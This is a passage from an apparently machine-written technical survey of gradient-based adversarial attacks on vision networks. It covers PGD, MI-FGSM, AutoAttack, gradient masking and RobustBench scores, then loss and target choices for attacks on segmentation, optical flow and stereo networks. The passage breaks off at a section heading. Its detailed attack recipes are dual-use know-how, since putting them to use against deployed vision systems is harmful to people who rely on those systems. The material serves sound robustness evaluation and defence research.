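Maximising the loss of a deep network over the ε-box looks very difficult because the loss can have many local maxima. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by treating the loss as linear. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious the problem was in practice by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

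The runs ended at different peaks. Two peaks were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles. Yet for each image the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach.

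Restarts still lowered accuracy somewhat. On their defended MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, 90.4% under 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. When an image is close to a class boundary, runs that reach similar loss values can still differ in whether they change the predicted class.

The experiment was part of a wider argument about training. Mądry and colleagues described a robust classifier as the solution to a min-max problem:

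minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation of each image with the weights θ fixed. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those worst cases. Training on FGSM images solves the same problem with a linear approximation of the inner maximisation.

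Training this way requires the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to θ. Danskin's theorem shows that, for a smooth loss, this is the ordinary gradient of L at the worst perturbation. A training step can therefore run the attack, hold the resulting δ fixed and update the weights as usual. The theorem's conditions are not met in practice, because common networks have units that are not smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

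If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it. PGD can't prove that the maximum is small, because it finds only one point of high loss in the box, and the loss may be higher elsewhere. So accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on true robustness, and a stronger attack may lower it.

A CIFAR-10 network trained on seven-step PGD images at ε = 8/255 classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The success of PGD training also depended on network size. Some small networks trained on PGD images gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images.

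### Momentum and transfer

When a black-box attacker reuses a perturbation computed on another network, multi-step attacks can do worse than FGSM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute this to a kind of overfitting. I-FGSM follows the gradient greedily at every step, so it tends to end in a poor local maximum of the network used to compute the perturbation, and the target network may not have a similar maximum there.

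Their remedy, MI-FGSM, steps along an accumulated gradient:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇xL(x(t), y) / ‖∇xL(x(t), y)‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1))

The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and μ = 0 gives I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm prevents a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the sum. With T steps, the step size is α = ε/T, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget ε even without a projection.

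Suppose the normalised gradient at one pixel is 0.5, then −0.2, then 0.4. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the accumulated values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times. The brief change of sign, which may be specific to one network, does not reverse the movement.

Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3 and tested them on three other ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified:

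| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

They repeated this with each of the four networks as the source, which gives twelve source-target pairs. MI-FGSM transferred best in all twelve. I-FGSM did worse than FGSM in ten, but slightly better in the other two, where perturbations made on Inception v4 or Inception-ResNet v2 were tested on Inception v3.

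Transfer was much weaker against networks trained on adversarial images from several other networks. Even with momentum, perturbations from Inception v3 fooled these networks only 7.8% to 15.2% of the time. Dong and colleagues improved on this by attacking several networks at once. They averaged the networks' logits, the scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities, because this worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. The method won both the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017.

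MI-FGSM has many successors. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive technique to at least eight momentum attacks and generally obtains higher transfer rates than the originals.

### Automatic step sizes and AutoAttack

An attack with a fixed step size must use the same step size to explore the box of allowed perturbations and to settle on a maximum of the loss. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) instead adjusts the step size according to the attack's progress. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

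APGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to carry any value from one side of the box to the other. Each update also keeps some momentum, with a weight of 0.75 on the new step and 0.25 on the previous movement. At certain checkpoints the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

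After halving the step size, the algorithm resumes from the best image found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval leaves time for exploration. If ε = 8/255 and the algorithm halves the step size at each of the first four checkpoints, it shrinks from 16/255 to 1/255 by iteration 70.

Croce and Hein also changed the loss, because cross-entropy fails on very confident networks. Suppose the logits for three classes are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all three by 1,000 leaves every decision of the network unchanged. The correct class now has a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the others to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero. Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

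DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

In the example, the value is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 1,000. It becomes positive when the network changes its label.

On 43 defended classifiers, changing the loss mattered more than changing the step size. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% and APGD left 54.00%. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. The older Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the numerator of DLR, did almost as well on average but was up to 21 points worse on some networks. With cross-entropy, APGD beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were defences with misleading gradients, where an extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best.

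AutoAttack combines APGD with other methods, so that one attack can succeed where another fails. It has four parts:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

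### Gradient masking

Many of those overestimates came from gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) uses the term for cases where the local gradient doesn't usefully point toward the nearest adversarial examples. A simple case is an overconfident network whose gradient is zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

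*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) summarises the three types described there. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the network contains an operation with no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the network adds randomness. Vanishing and exploding gradients are too small or too large for the attack to use.

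Gradient masking can occur without any of its obvious causes. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in fully differentiable networks with an added convolutional front end.

Researchers usually look for masking with comparisons like those in *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020):

- A multi-step attack should be stronger than a single step. If it isn't, the gradients may be leading it astray.
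- A white-box attack should be stronger than one that transfers a perturbation from another network, because the attacker has more information.
- Accuracy should approach zero as ε grows. With a change of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) illustrates the last check with classifiers for voting. With ε = 255/255, an attacker can replace the entire image, yet one ResNet-20 classified 16% of the images correctly under a momentum attack. The network could not have been robust to such changes, so the attack must have failed.

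Plotting the loss around an image can also help. For the defence known as "Ensemble everything everywhere", the plot was full of spikes, where gradient steps easily get stuck. Much of the roughness came from random preprocessing. When the evaluators used the same random choices in every run, the loss surface became much smoother, though one significant local minimum remained.

A defence can pass all these checks and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating a check for five common signs of masking as sufficient. They focus on defences that inject random noise into the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist and warns that completely ineffective defences could probably satisfy every item.

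The alternative is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists several cases in which such an attack lowered the score from AutoAttack:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Repeated runs of Square Attack, plus APGD |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Perturbations from the network on which it was built |
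| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with a substitute gradient |
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a substitute gradient |

The substitute gradient comes from backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the network normally in the forward pass but replaces the troublesome operation with a smoother one when computing the gradient.

### Current robustness of classifiers

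RobustBench measures L∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. An undefended network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network is listed at 44.04% under attack, less than two points below the 45.8% they measured with 20-step PGD, so their estimate has held up well, unlike many later ones.

The best entry, a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, reaches 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. More data and larger networks account for much of the progress since 2017. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) cites both the use of 50 million extra images on CIFAR-10 and the move to larger architectures on ImageNet.

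For ImageNet, the leaderboard uses a smaller budget of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the highest score under AutoAttack as 62.12%, with 78.80% on clean images, for another MeanSparse network. This score may be somewhat too high, because adaptive attacks lowered both MeanSparse results on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard may also omit later progress, since its newest models date from 2024.

Defended classifiers are still less accurate on ordinary images than undefended ones. Bunzel compared 184 defended classifiers with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet under L∞ budgets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 17.47 points, and the best network there classified only 44.78% of attacked images correctly.

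These scores also depend heavily on the size of the budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, PGD training gave a medium-sized CIFAR-10 classifier 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Accuracy was 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

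## Choosing a loss and a target when the output is a field

A gradient-sign attack needs a single number to raise or lower, but an optical flow network makes a separate error at every pixel. The attacker must therefore choose how to measure the error at each pixel and what to compare the output with.

### One sign step for many pixels

The simplest way to get a single number is to add up the losses of all the pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues write PGD for dense prediction in this form:

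x(t+1) = Clip { x(t) + α · sign(∇x Σᵢ ℓ(f(x(t))ᵢ, yᵢ)) }

Here f(x)ᵢ is the network's output at pixel i, yᵢ is the reference for that pixel, and ℓ is the loss at one pixel. Clip again keeps the input within the ε-box and the valid colour range. For optical flow, x can contain both frames. A targeted attack uses the attacker's chosen output as yᵢ and subtracts the step.

As with classifiers, the sign step ignores the overall scale of the loss, so summing the loss over the image gives the same step as averaging it. Scale matters when an attack also penalizes large perturbations, because the penalty and the original loss have to balance. For one such attack, Schmalfuss and colleagues set the penalty weight to 500,000 with the AEE as the loss, but to 5 or 7 million with the squared error.

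The relative weight of the output pixels affects the signs of the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient entry for one colour value is a sum with one term per output pixel. Each term depends on how sensitive that pixel's output is to the colour value and on the size of the gradient of the pixel's loss with respect to its output. If some terms are positive and others negative, the sign of the entry depends on which group has the larger total magnitude.

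Suppose three pixels have errors of 10, 1 and 0.1 pixels, and raising one colour value by a small amount h changes these errors by −0.2h, +0.9h and +0.9h. The sum of the errors rises by 1.6h, so an attack on the end-point error raises the colour value. The sum of the squared errors changes by

2 × 10 × (−0.2h) + 2 × 1 × 0.9h + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9h = −2.02h

so an attack on the squared error lowers it.

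### How hard each loss pulls

The pull of the squared error is twice the error. The gradient of the end-point error is a vector of length 1 that points away from the reference, so its pull is the same at any distance:

| Error at the pixel | Squared error: pull | Share of total | EPE: pull | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 px | 20 | 90.1% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 1 px | 2 | 9.0% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 0.1 px | 0.2 | 0.9% | 1 | 33.3% |

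In an untargeted attack, the squared error concentrates on the pixels where the predicted flow is already most wrong. In a targeted attack, the error is the remaining distance to the target, so the squared error concentrates on the pixels farthest from the target, while the end-point error (EPE) gives just as much weight to pixels that have almost reached it.

An attacker who uses the AEE as the loss follows the gradient of the usual score. The AEE gave the strongest attacks on RAFT when Schmalfuss and colleagues compared losses. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) found in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* that an ℓ2 loss did more damage than cosine similarity or an ℓ1 loss, which adds the absolute errors of the two flow components. Papers use the name "ℓ2 loss" for both the squared error and the EPE, so this result does not show which of those two is better.

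Cross-entropy is the usual loss for segmentation. With two labels, its gradient with respect to the difference between their scores has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. For a classifier, taking the sign of the gradient removes this factor, but in a segmentation network every pixel has its own p, so the factor weights some pixels more than others. A confidently wrong pixel, with p = 0.01, has a weight of 0.99, which is 99 times the 0.01 weight of a confidently right pixel, with p = 0.99.

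Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attack can mostly raise the loss at pixels whose labels have already changed. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that PGD may keep raising the total loss without changing any more labels.

### Early attacks on segmentation and detection

An early remedy was to drop such pixels from the sum. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced an attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It first assigns every pixel a wrong label by shuffling the classes at random, so that, for example, every dog pixel should become a train pixel. It then lowers the loss

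L = Σᵢ (score of the correct label at pixel i − score of the assigned wrong label at pixel i)

At each iteration, the loss sums scores over only the pixels that the network still labels correctly. The scores are the network's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, so the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel's scores stays constant until the pixel's label changes, then drops to zero. If the pixel returns to its correct label, it re-enters the sum.

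DAG divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry and multiplies the result by 0.5, on a colour scale from 0 to 255, instead of taking a sign step. A gradient of (4, −1, 0.5) gives a step of (0.5, −0.125, 0.0625), whereas a sign step of the same L∞ norm would be (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). DAG also has no fixed budget. The perturbation stays small because the steps are small and the attack ends when no correctly labelled pixels remain, or after 200 iterations. According to *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), on a dataset such as Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, an attack rarely changes the label of every pixel, even after hundreds of iterations. DAG's released code therefore stops once 99% of the pixels are wrong.

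Xie and colleagues measured the damage by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, DAG lowered the mIoU of the segmentation network FCN-VGG from 65.49% to 4.09% after an average of 54 iterations. Shuffling the rows and columns of the same perturbations left the score at 65.47%, so the damage came from the perturbations' spatial pattern rather than their size.

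The same method worked on object detection, with candidate boxes in place of pixels. A detector proposes new boxes once the image has changed, and it might label these correctly, so Xie and colleagues attacked about 3,000 overlapping boxes per image instead of 300. Most possible boxes then lay close to one under attack. The average precision of one detector fell from 69.14% to 5.92%. The perturbations transferred poorly between architectures. Those made for FCN-VGG lowered the mIoU of a segmentation network built on ResNet-101 only from 76.11% to 73.98%.

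*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) keeps the summed cross-entropy and applies untargeted and targeted versions of FGSM and I-FGSM to eight segmentation architectures. It uses budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, and takes its step size and number of steps from Kurakin and colleagues' work on classifiers. It reports the IoU ratio, the IoU under attack divided by the IoU on clean images. Even the smallest budget caused errors in every network.

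Some findings from classification did not hold for segmentation. Mądry and colleagues had found small classifiers to be the most vulnerable, but Arnab and colleagues found that E-Net (1.5 MB of weights) was affected about as much as Dilated-Net (512.6 MB). Dilated-Net did better only under single-step attacks with budgets of 4 or more. PSPNet, the most accurate network on clean Pascal VOC images, scored lower under attack than DeepLab v2 at every budget.

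Single-step attacks were also unexpectedly strong on Cityscapes. FGSM with a budget of 32 reduced PSPNet's IoU ratio to 2.5% on Cityscapes, compared with 27.9% on Pascal VOC. At high budgets on Cityscapes, single-step attacks seemed to do more damage than multi-step ones, which on a classifier would be a sign that the multi-step attack had failed. Arnab and colleagues suggest that something about Cityscapes, perhaps its less varied images, leads networks to learn weights more susceptible to single-step attacks.

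They also found that ending a network with a conditional random field, a component that makes the labels of related pixels more consistent, made untargeted attacks less effective. The effect resembled gradient masking, although nobody had added the component as a defence.

### Attacking a score that has no gradient

The mIoU depends on each pixel's final label, so it stays constant under small changes to the network's scores and then jumps when a label changes. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, which is why attacks on segmentation use cross-entropy or a similar substitute. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a substitute that stays closer to the score that the attacker wants to damage. For a correct answer y and a wrong answer ŷ, their loss is

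Houdini = P(m < γ) × (task loss of ŷ), with m = score of y − score of ŷ

The task loss can be any measure of how bad the answer is, even one without a gradient, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Multiplying the task loss by the probability gives a differentiable product. As the network becomes more confident in ŷ, the probability approaches 1, so the product approaches the task loss.

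The gradient with respect to each of the two scores has magnitude 0.399 × e^(−m²/2) × (task loss), where m is the difference between the scores. For a task loss of 1, this is 0.399 when the scores are equal, 0.242 when they differ by 1, and 0.004 when they differ by 3. Houdini's gradient is therefore largest for answers that are close to changing, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy is largest for confident mistakes.

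If the network's own prediction is still correct, the task loss and the gradient are both zero. Cisse and colleagues avoid this by setting ŷ to a wrong prediction, such as the one with the second-highest score.

The Houdini loss was tested on human pose estimation, in which a network locates a person's joints. Such networks often train on the squared error of heat maps that show where each joint might be, but they are usually scored by the percentage of joints placed within a tolerance, here half the size of the person's head. An untargeted attack with Houdini brought this percentage to zero in about 100 iterations. The same attack with the squared error had not reached zero after 300, and its final perturbation was nearly twice as large (a root-mean-square change of 0.0093 instead of 0.0048). In targeted attacks, which impose the pose from another picture, the difference was smaller, with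 changes of 0.0089 for the squared error and 0.0079 for Houdini. The attacks with both losses used normalised gradients instead of signs.

This problem affects only some optical flow metrics. The AEE is differentiable wherever the two flow vectors differ, so an attacker can use it directly. Like the pose score, F1-all has thresholds, so an attack on it would need a substitute.

### Losses with no gradient at the starting point

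A loss can be differentiable almost everywhere and still give the attack no direction. Cosine similarity, which the earliest flow attacks used, is one example. For a predicted vector v and a target vector t, it is

cos φ = ⟨v, t⟩ / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

where φ is the angle between them. If the target is zero flow, both the numerator and the denominator are zero. Software usually keeps the denominator slightly above zero, which makes the result 0 for every prediction. The loss is then flat, its gradient is zero, and so is every sign step. A random start cannot help, because the loss is flat everywhere. When Schmalfuss and colleagues tried this combination on RAFT, the perturbation kept its initial values.

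With other targets, cosine similarity has a pull of |sin φ| / ‖v‖. The gradient can turn a vector but not change its length, so a prediction of (100, 0) matches a target of (1, 0) perfectly. The pull is strongest on slow pixels. At a right angle to the target, a vector of length 0.1 has 100 times the pull of a vector of length 10, so a nearly static background can contribute more to the gradient than a moving car.

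The gradient of the cosine loss is also zero when the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions, because sin 180° = 0. This happens at every pixel of the clean image if the target is the network's own flow reversed. The first attack on optical flow, by Anurag Ranjan and colleagues, used this loss and target. But it optimised a patch, and pasting a patch into the frames changes the prediction before the attacker computes the first gradient, so the vectors are no longer exactly opposite everywhere.

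An untargeted attack can stall in a similar way. Many videos have no known true flow, so an attacker may try to push the output away from the flow f(x) that the network predicts for the clean frames. With the squared error, the loss is

L(δ) = Σᵢ ‖f(x + δ)ᵢ − f(x)ᵢ‖²

At δ = 0 this loss is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and FGSM returns the clean frames unchanged. The end-point error isn't differentiable there, just as |a| isn't at a = 0, and the software returns either zero or an invalid number for the gradient.

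Classifiers do not have this problem. An attack on the predicted label works because the network gives that label a probability below 1. If the probability is 0.9, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's logit has magnitude 0.1. When a flow network's prediction is compared with itself, the error is zero and the attack has no gradient to follow.

A random start solves the problem. Suppose that changing two colour values by a and b changes one flow component by 3a − b. The loss is (3a − b)² and its gradient is 2(3a − b) × (3, −1). Three starting points give:

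| Start (a, b) | Change in flow | Gradient | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | none |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | (0.12, −0.04) | up, down |
| (−0.01, 0.01) | −0.04 | (−0.24, 0.08) | down, up |

With a budget of 0.1, both random starts lead to a corner of the box where the flow has changed by 0.4, but in opposite directions, so the start determines the direction.

In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the clean prediction as the reference when the true flow is missing. They attack RAFT by changing only the first frame, with FGSM or ten steps of PGD at ε = 10/256. Their printed FGSM formula starts at the clean frame, where this reference gives no usable gradient direction. Since FGSM did disturb the flow in their tests, the code presumably starts from a slightly different frame or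 handles the first step differently.

Another solution is to compare the output with the true flow, since no network predicts it exactly. The attack then enlarges the errors that the network already makes. If the true flow is (6, 8) and the prediction is (9, 12), the gradient of the EPE pushes the prediction further out along the same line. Benchmark test sets usually withhold the true flow, as Agnihotri and colleagues note. On KITTI's training scenes, the true flow covers only part of each image, so the remaining pixels add nothing to the loss. A targeted attack doesn't need the true flow, because the attacker chooses the flow to compare the output with.

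### Target flows

The most common target is zero flow, which makes the network predict no motion. Another is the negative of the initial flow, so that a car moving left seems to move right.

The first step of an attack is the same whether the target is zero flow or reversed flow. For a predicted vector of (6, 8), the difference from the target is (6, 8) with zero flow and (12, 16) with reversed flow. Both differences point in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the EPE has the same gradient in both cases. With the squared error, the gradient for reversed flow is exactly twice as long at every pixel, but taking the sign removes this factor. FGSM from the clean frames therefore computes the same perturbation for both targets. In multi-step attacks, the perturbations differ from the second step on, when the prediction has changed.

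The reversed flow is twice as far from the initial flow as zero flow is, so reaching it does twice the damage. But the reversed flow depends on how the scene moves, whereas zero flow is the same for every pair of frames. Schmalfuss and colleagues consider zero flow especially useful for universal perturbations, which have to work on many frames. However, a zero-flow attack can do little damage in scenes with little motion. If the average predicted motion is 2 pixels, even a perfect attack changes the prediction by only 2 pixels on average.

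A target can also be unrelated to the scene, which tests how far an attacker can control the output. Schrodi and colleagues used I-FGSM to make networks output the flow of a different KITTI scene or a flow field shaped like the number 42. Schmalfuss and colleagues used a flow field from the animated film Sintel as the target for KITTI frames, and came close to it with an average distortion of 10% of the colour range.

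For a classifier, an attacker can try every wrong label and keep the most damaging result, so targeted attacks can replace an untargeted one. There are infinitely many flow fields, so an attacker cannot try them all, and a network that withstands the zero-flow attack may still be vulnerable to some other target.

### Measuring success

Because flow has no label to change, any threshold for a successful attack is a choice. Suppose that after an attack the predicted flow vectors at four pixels are 0.5, 2, 4 and 20 pixels from their targets. The success rate is 25% with a threshold of 1 pixel, 50% with 3 pixels and 75% with 5 pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by plotting the share of pixels whose flow is within each distance of the target.

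Most papers report an average distance instead, and there are three to choose from. Schmalfuss and colleagues define two of them, calling the AEE between the attacked flow and the target "attack strength" and the AEE between the attacked flow and the initial flow "adversarial robustness". These names are confusing because lower values mean a stronger attack and a more robust network, so "distance to target" and "distance from initial flow" are clearer. The third measure is the distance to ground truth, which is the ordinary benchmark error computed on the attacked frames.

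The three can disagree. Take a pixel with a true flow of (6, 8), an initial prediction of (9, 12) and a target of zero:

| Prediction | Distance to target | Distance from initial flow | Distance to ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 12), no attack | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| (18, 24) | 30 | 15 | 20 |

The attack moves the network's output through the correct flow on the way to the target, so an attack with a small budget would appear to improve the network. The outputs in the last two rows are equally far from the initial flow, but only one reached the target. The distance to target is therefore suited to comparing attacks that share a target and a budget, while the distance from initial flow measures how far a network's output moved.

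### The dispute over ground truth

Schmalfuss and colleagues argue against using ground truth to measure robustness, first because the distance to ground truth mixes robustness with accuracy. A network with a large error on clean frames will also have a large error under attack, even if the attack doesn't change its output. They want to report robustness and accuracy separately, especially since improving one may worsen the other.

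Their second reason is that the altered frames may have a different true flow, which is unknown when the attack covers the whole image. Lao and colleagues instead assume that the perturbation is too small to affect the physical motion between the frames, and keep the ground truth fixed.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. KITTI's laser scanner measures the motion of the actual scene, which does not change when someone alters the pixels. But optical flow is usually defined as apparent motion. If an attacker adds the same faint pattern to both frames over a blank moving wall, the only visible texture there stays still, so zero is a defensible answer for the apparent motion. In well-textured regions, a faint perturbation gives little reason to revise the true flow.

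A patch obviously changes the true flow. Schrodi and colleagues pasted a patch at the same place in both frames and set the true flow under it to zero. With a striped patch 153 pixels wide at a typical location, RAFT's average error fell from 5.86 to 5.17 pixels, and SpyNet's fell from 24.26 to 22.20. The errors probably fell because the patch replaced some difficult pixels with a static area that the networks could estimate well. The networks had not become better at estimating the original motion.

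The choice matters more when the attack's effect is small. By the triangle inequality, the attacked flow's distance to ground truth differs from its distance to the initial flow by at most the network's error on clean frames, provided that all three are averaged over the same pixels and the ground truth stays fixed. If that error is 2 pixels and an attack moves the flow by 20, the distance to ground truth lies between 18 and 22, and the damage is clear from either measure. If the attack moves the flow by only 1 pixel, the distance to ground truth lies between 1 and 3, so it may be lower than before the attack.

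## Gradient-sign attacks on stereo and optical flow networks

Optical flow and stereo networks both match points between two images. Schrodi and colleagues recall that this once seemed to make them poor targets for adversarial attacks. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) disrupted flow networks by pasting a patch into both frames. In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) then showed that the sign attacks devised for classifiers also work on matching, starting with stereo.

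### Stereo networks

A stereo network receives two pictures taken at the same moment by cameras side by side. After a standard alignment of the images, a point at column x in the left image appears at column x − D in the same row of the right image. The shift D is the disparity, and it gives the distance of the point:

distance = (focal length × gap between the cameras) / D

Stereo matching is related to optical flow but simpler, because it estimates one number per pixel, the disparity, instead of two. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 35 pixels means a distance of 10 metres, and one of 7 pixels means 50 metres. An error that raised the smaller disparity from 7 to 10 pixels would reduce the estimated distance to 35 metres.

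*Stereopagnosia* applies FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM to the stereo networks PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet. Perturbations too faint to notice substantially changed the disparity map and the apparent shape of the scene. They also transferred to networks with different architectures and training losses.

In examples made with FGSM at ε = 0.002, however, a perturbation computed for one stereo pair was much less effective on the next pair from the same moving cameras. An attacker would therefore have to compute a new perturbation for each stereo pair in the video.

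For average errors on stereo networks, a later experiment is useful because it also tests how the attack works. Sign attacks on stereo normally perturb the two images independently, so a point can become slightly brighter in one and darker in the other. The network might fail simply because the two views no longer agree. Cheng, Wu and Healey (2022), in *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, removed this possibility with a constrained version of PGD. It uses the true disparity to add the same change P to both views of each point:

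left(x, y) + P(x − D, y) and right(x, y) + P(x, y)

Hidden points, which have no match, stay unchanged. The colour difference between matching pixels is the same before and after this attack, and the added pattern could even help a network that matches well, because it marks the correct correspondence. The attack took 20 steps of 0.01 from a zero perturbation. The average disparity errors on KITTI 2015, in pixels, were:

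| Network | Clean | Same change in both views, ε = 0.03 | Same change, ε = 0.06 | Independent changes, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.28 | 29.05 | 84.04 | 91.08 |
| GANet-Deep | 0.25 | 3.93 | 9.75 | 23.75 |
| LEAStereo | 0.37 | 4.02 | 11.38 | 14.71 |

The clean errors are low partly because the networks had been fine-tuned on these KITTI training images. Independent changes were always more damaging, but consistent ones still caused errors of more than 3 pixels at 55% of PSMNet's pixels, compared with 0.16% on clean images. So the attack can work through the learned features that the network compares, without making matching pixels look different.

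Cheng and colleagues then replaced those features with a fixed rule that records whether each neighbour of a pixel is at least as bright as the pixel. With this change, their own network's error rose only from 0.36 to 0.88 pixels under the constrained attack and to 1.81 under the independent one. Some of this improvement may come from gradient masking, since a brightness comparison has no useful derivative. When they substituted a differentiable approximation, the attack could still alter the network's output.

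### One perturbation for each frame

Schrodi and colleagues took over the procedure from "Stereopagnosia" for optical flow. Let I₁ and I₂ be the two frames, f the network and y the reference flow. At each step, both frames move:

I₁(t+1) = Clip₁ { I₁(t) + α · sign(∇I₁ L(f(I₁(t), I₂(t)), y)) }

I₂(t+1) = Clip₂ { I₂(t) + α · sign(∇I₂ L(f(I₁(t), I₂(t)), y)) }

Clip₁ keeps the first frame within ε of its clean version and within the valid colour range, and Clip₂ does the same for the second. One backward pass gives the gradients for both frames, so perturbing both takes no more passes than perturbing one.

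For a classifier, the first-order gain of a sign step is ε‖g‖₁. With gradients g₁ and g₂ for the two frames, it is

ε‖g₁‖₁ + ε‖g₂‖₁

because an L∞ budget limits every colour value separately and the frames do not compete for it. If both gradients have the same norm, attacking the second frame doubles the gain. Under an L2 budget shared between the frames, it would raise the gain only by a factor of √2.

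Changes to the two frames can also reinforce each other, since a correlation layer multiplies features of one frame by features of the other. Suppose a position in the first frame has the feature vector (1, 0). Its correct match in the second frame has (0.92, 0.1), and a wrong position has (0.8, 0.5). If an attacker can shift every entry by 0.05, the inner products become:

| Vectors changed | Correct match | Wrong match |
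|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| First frame: (0.95, 0.05) | 0.879 | 0.785 |
| Second frame: (0.87, 0.05) and (0.85, 0.55) | 0.870 | 0.850 |
| Both | 0.829 | 0.835 |

The wrong match wins only when both frames change.

### Untargeted attacks on flow networks

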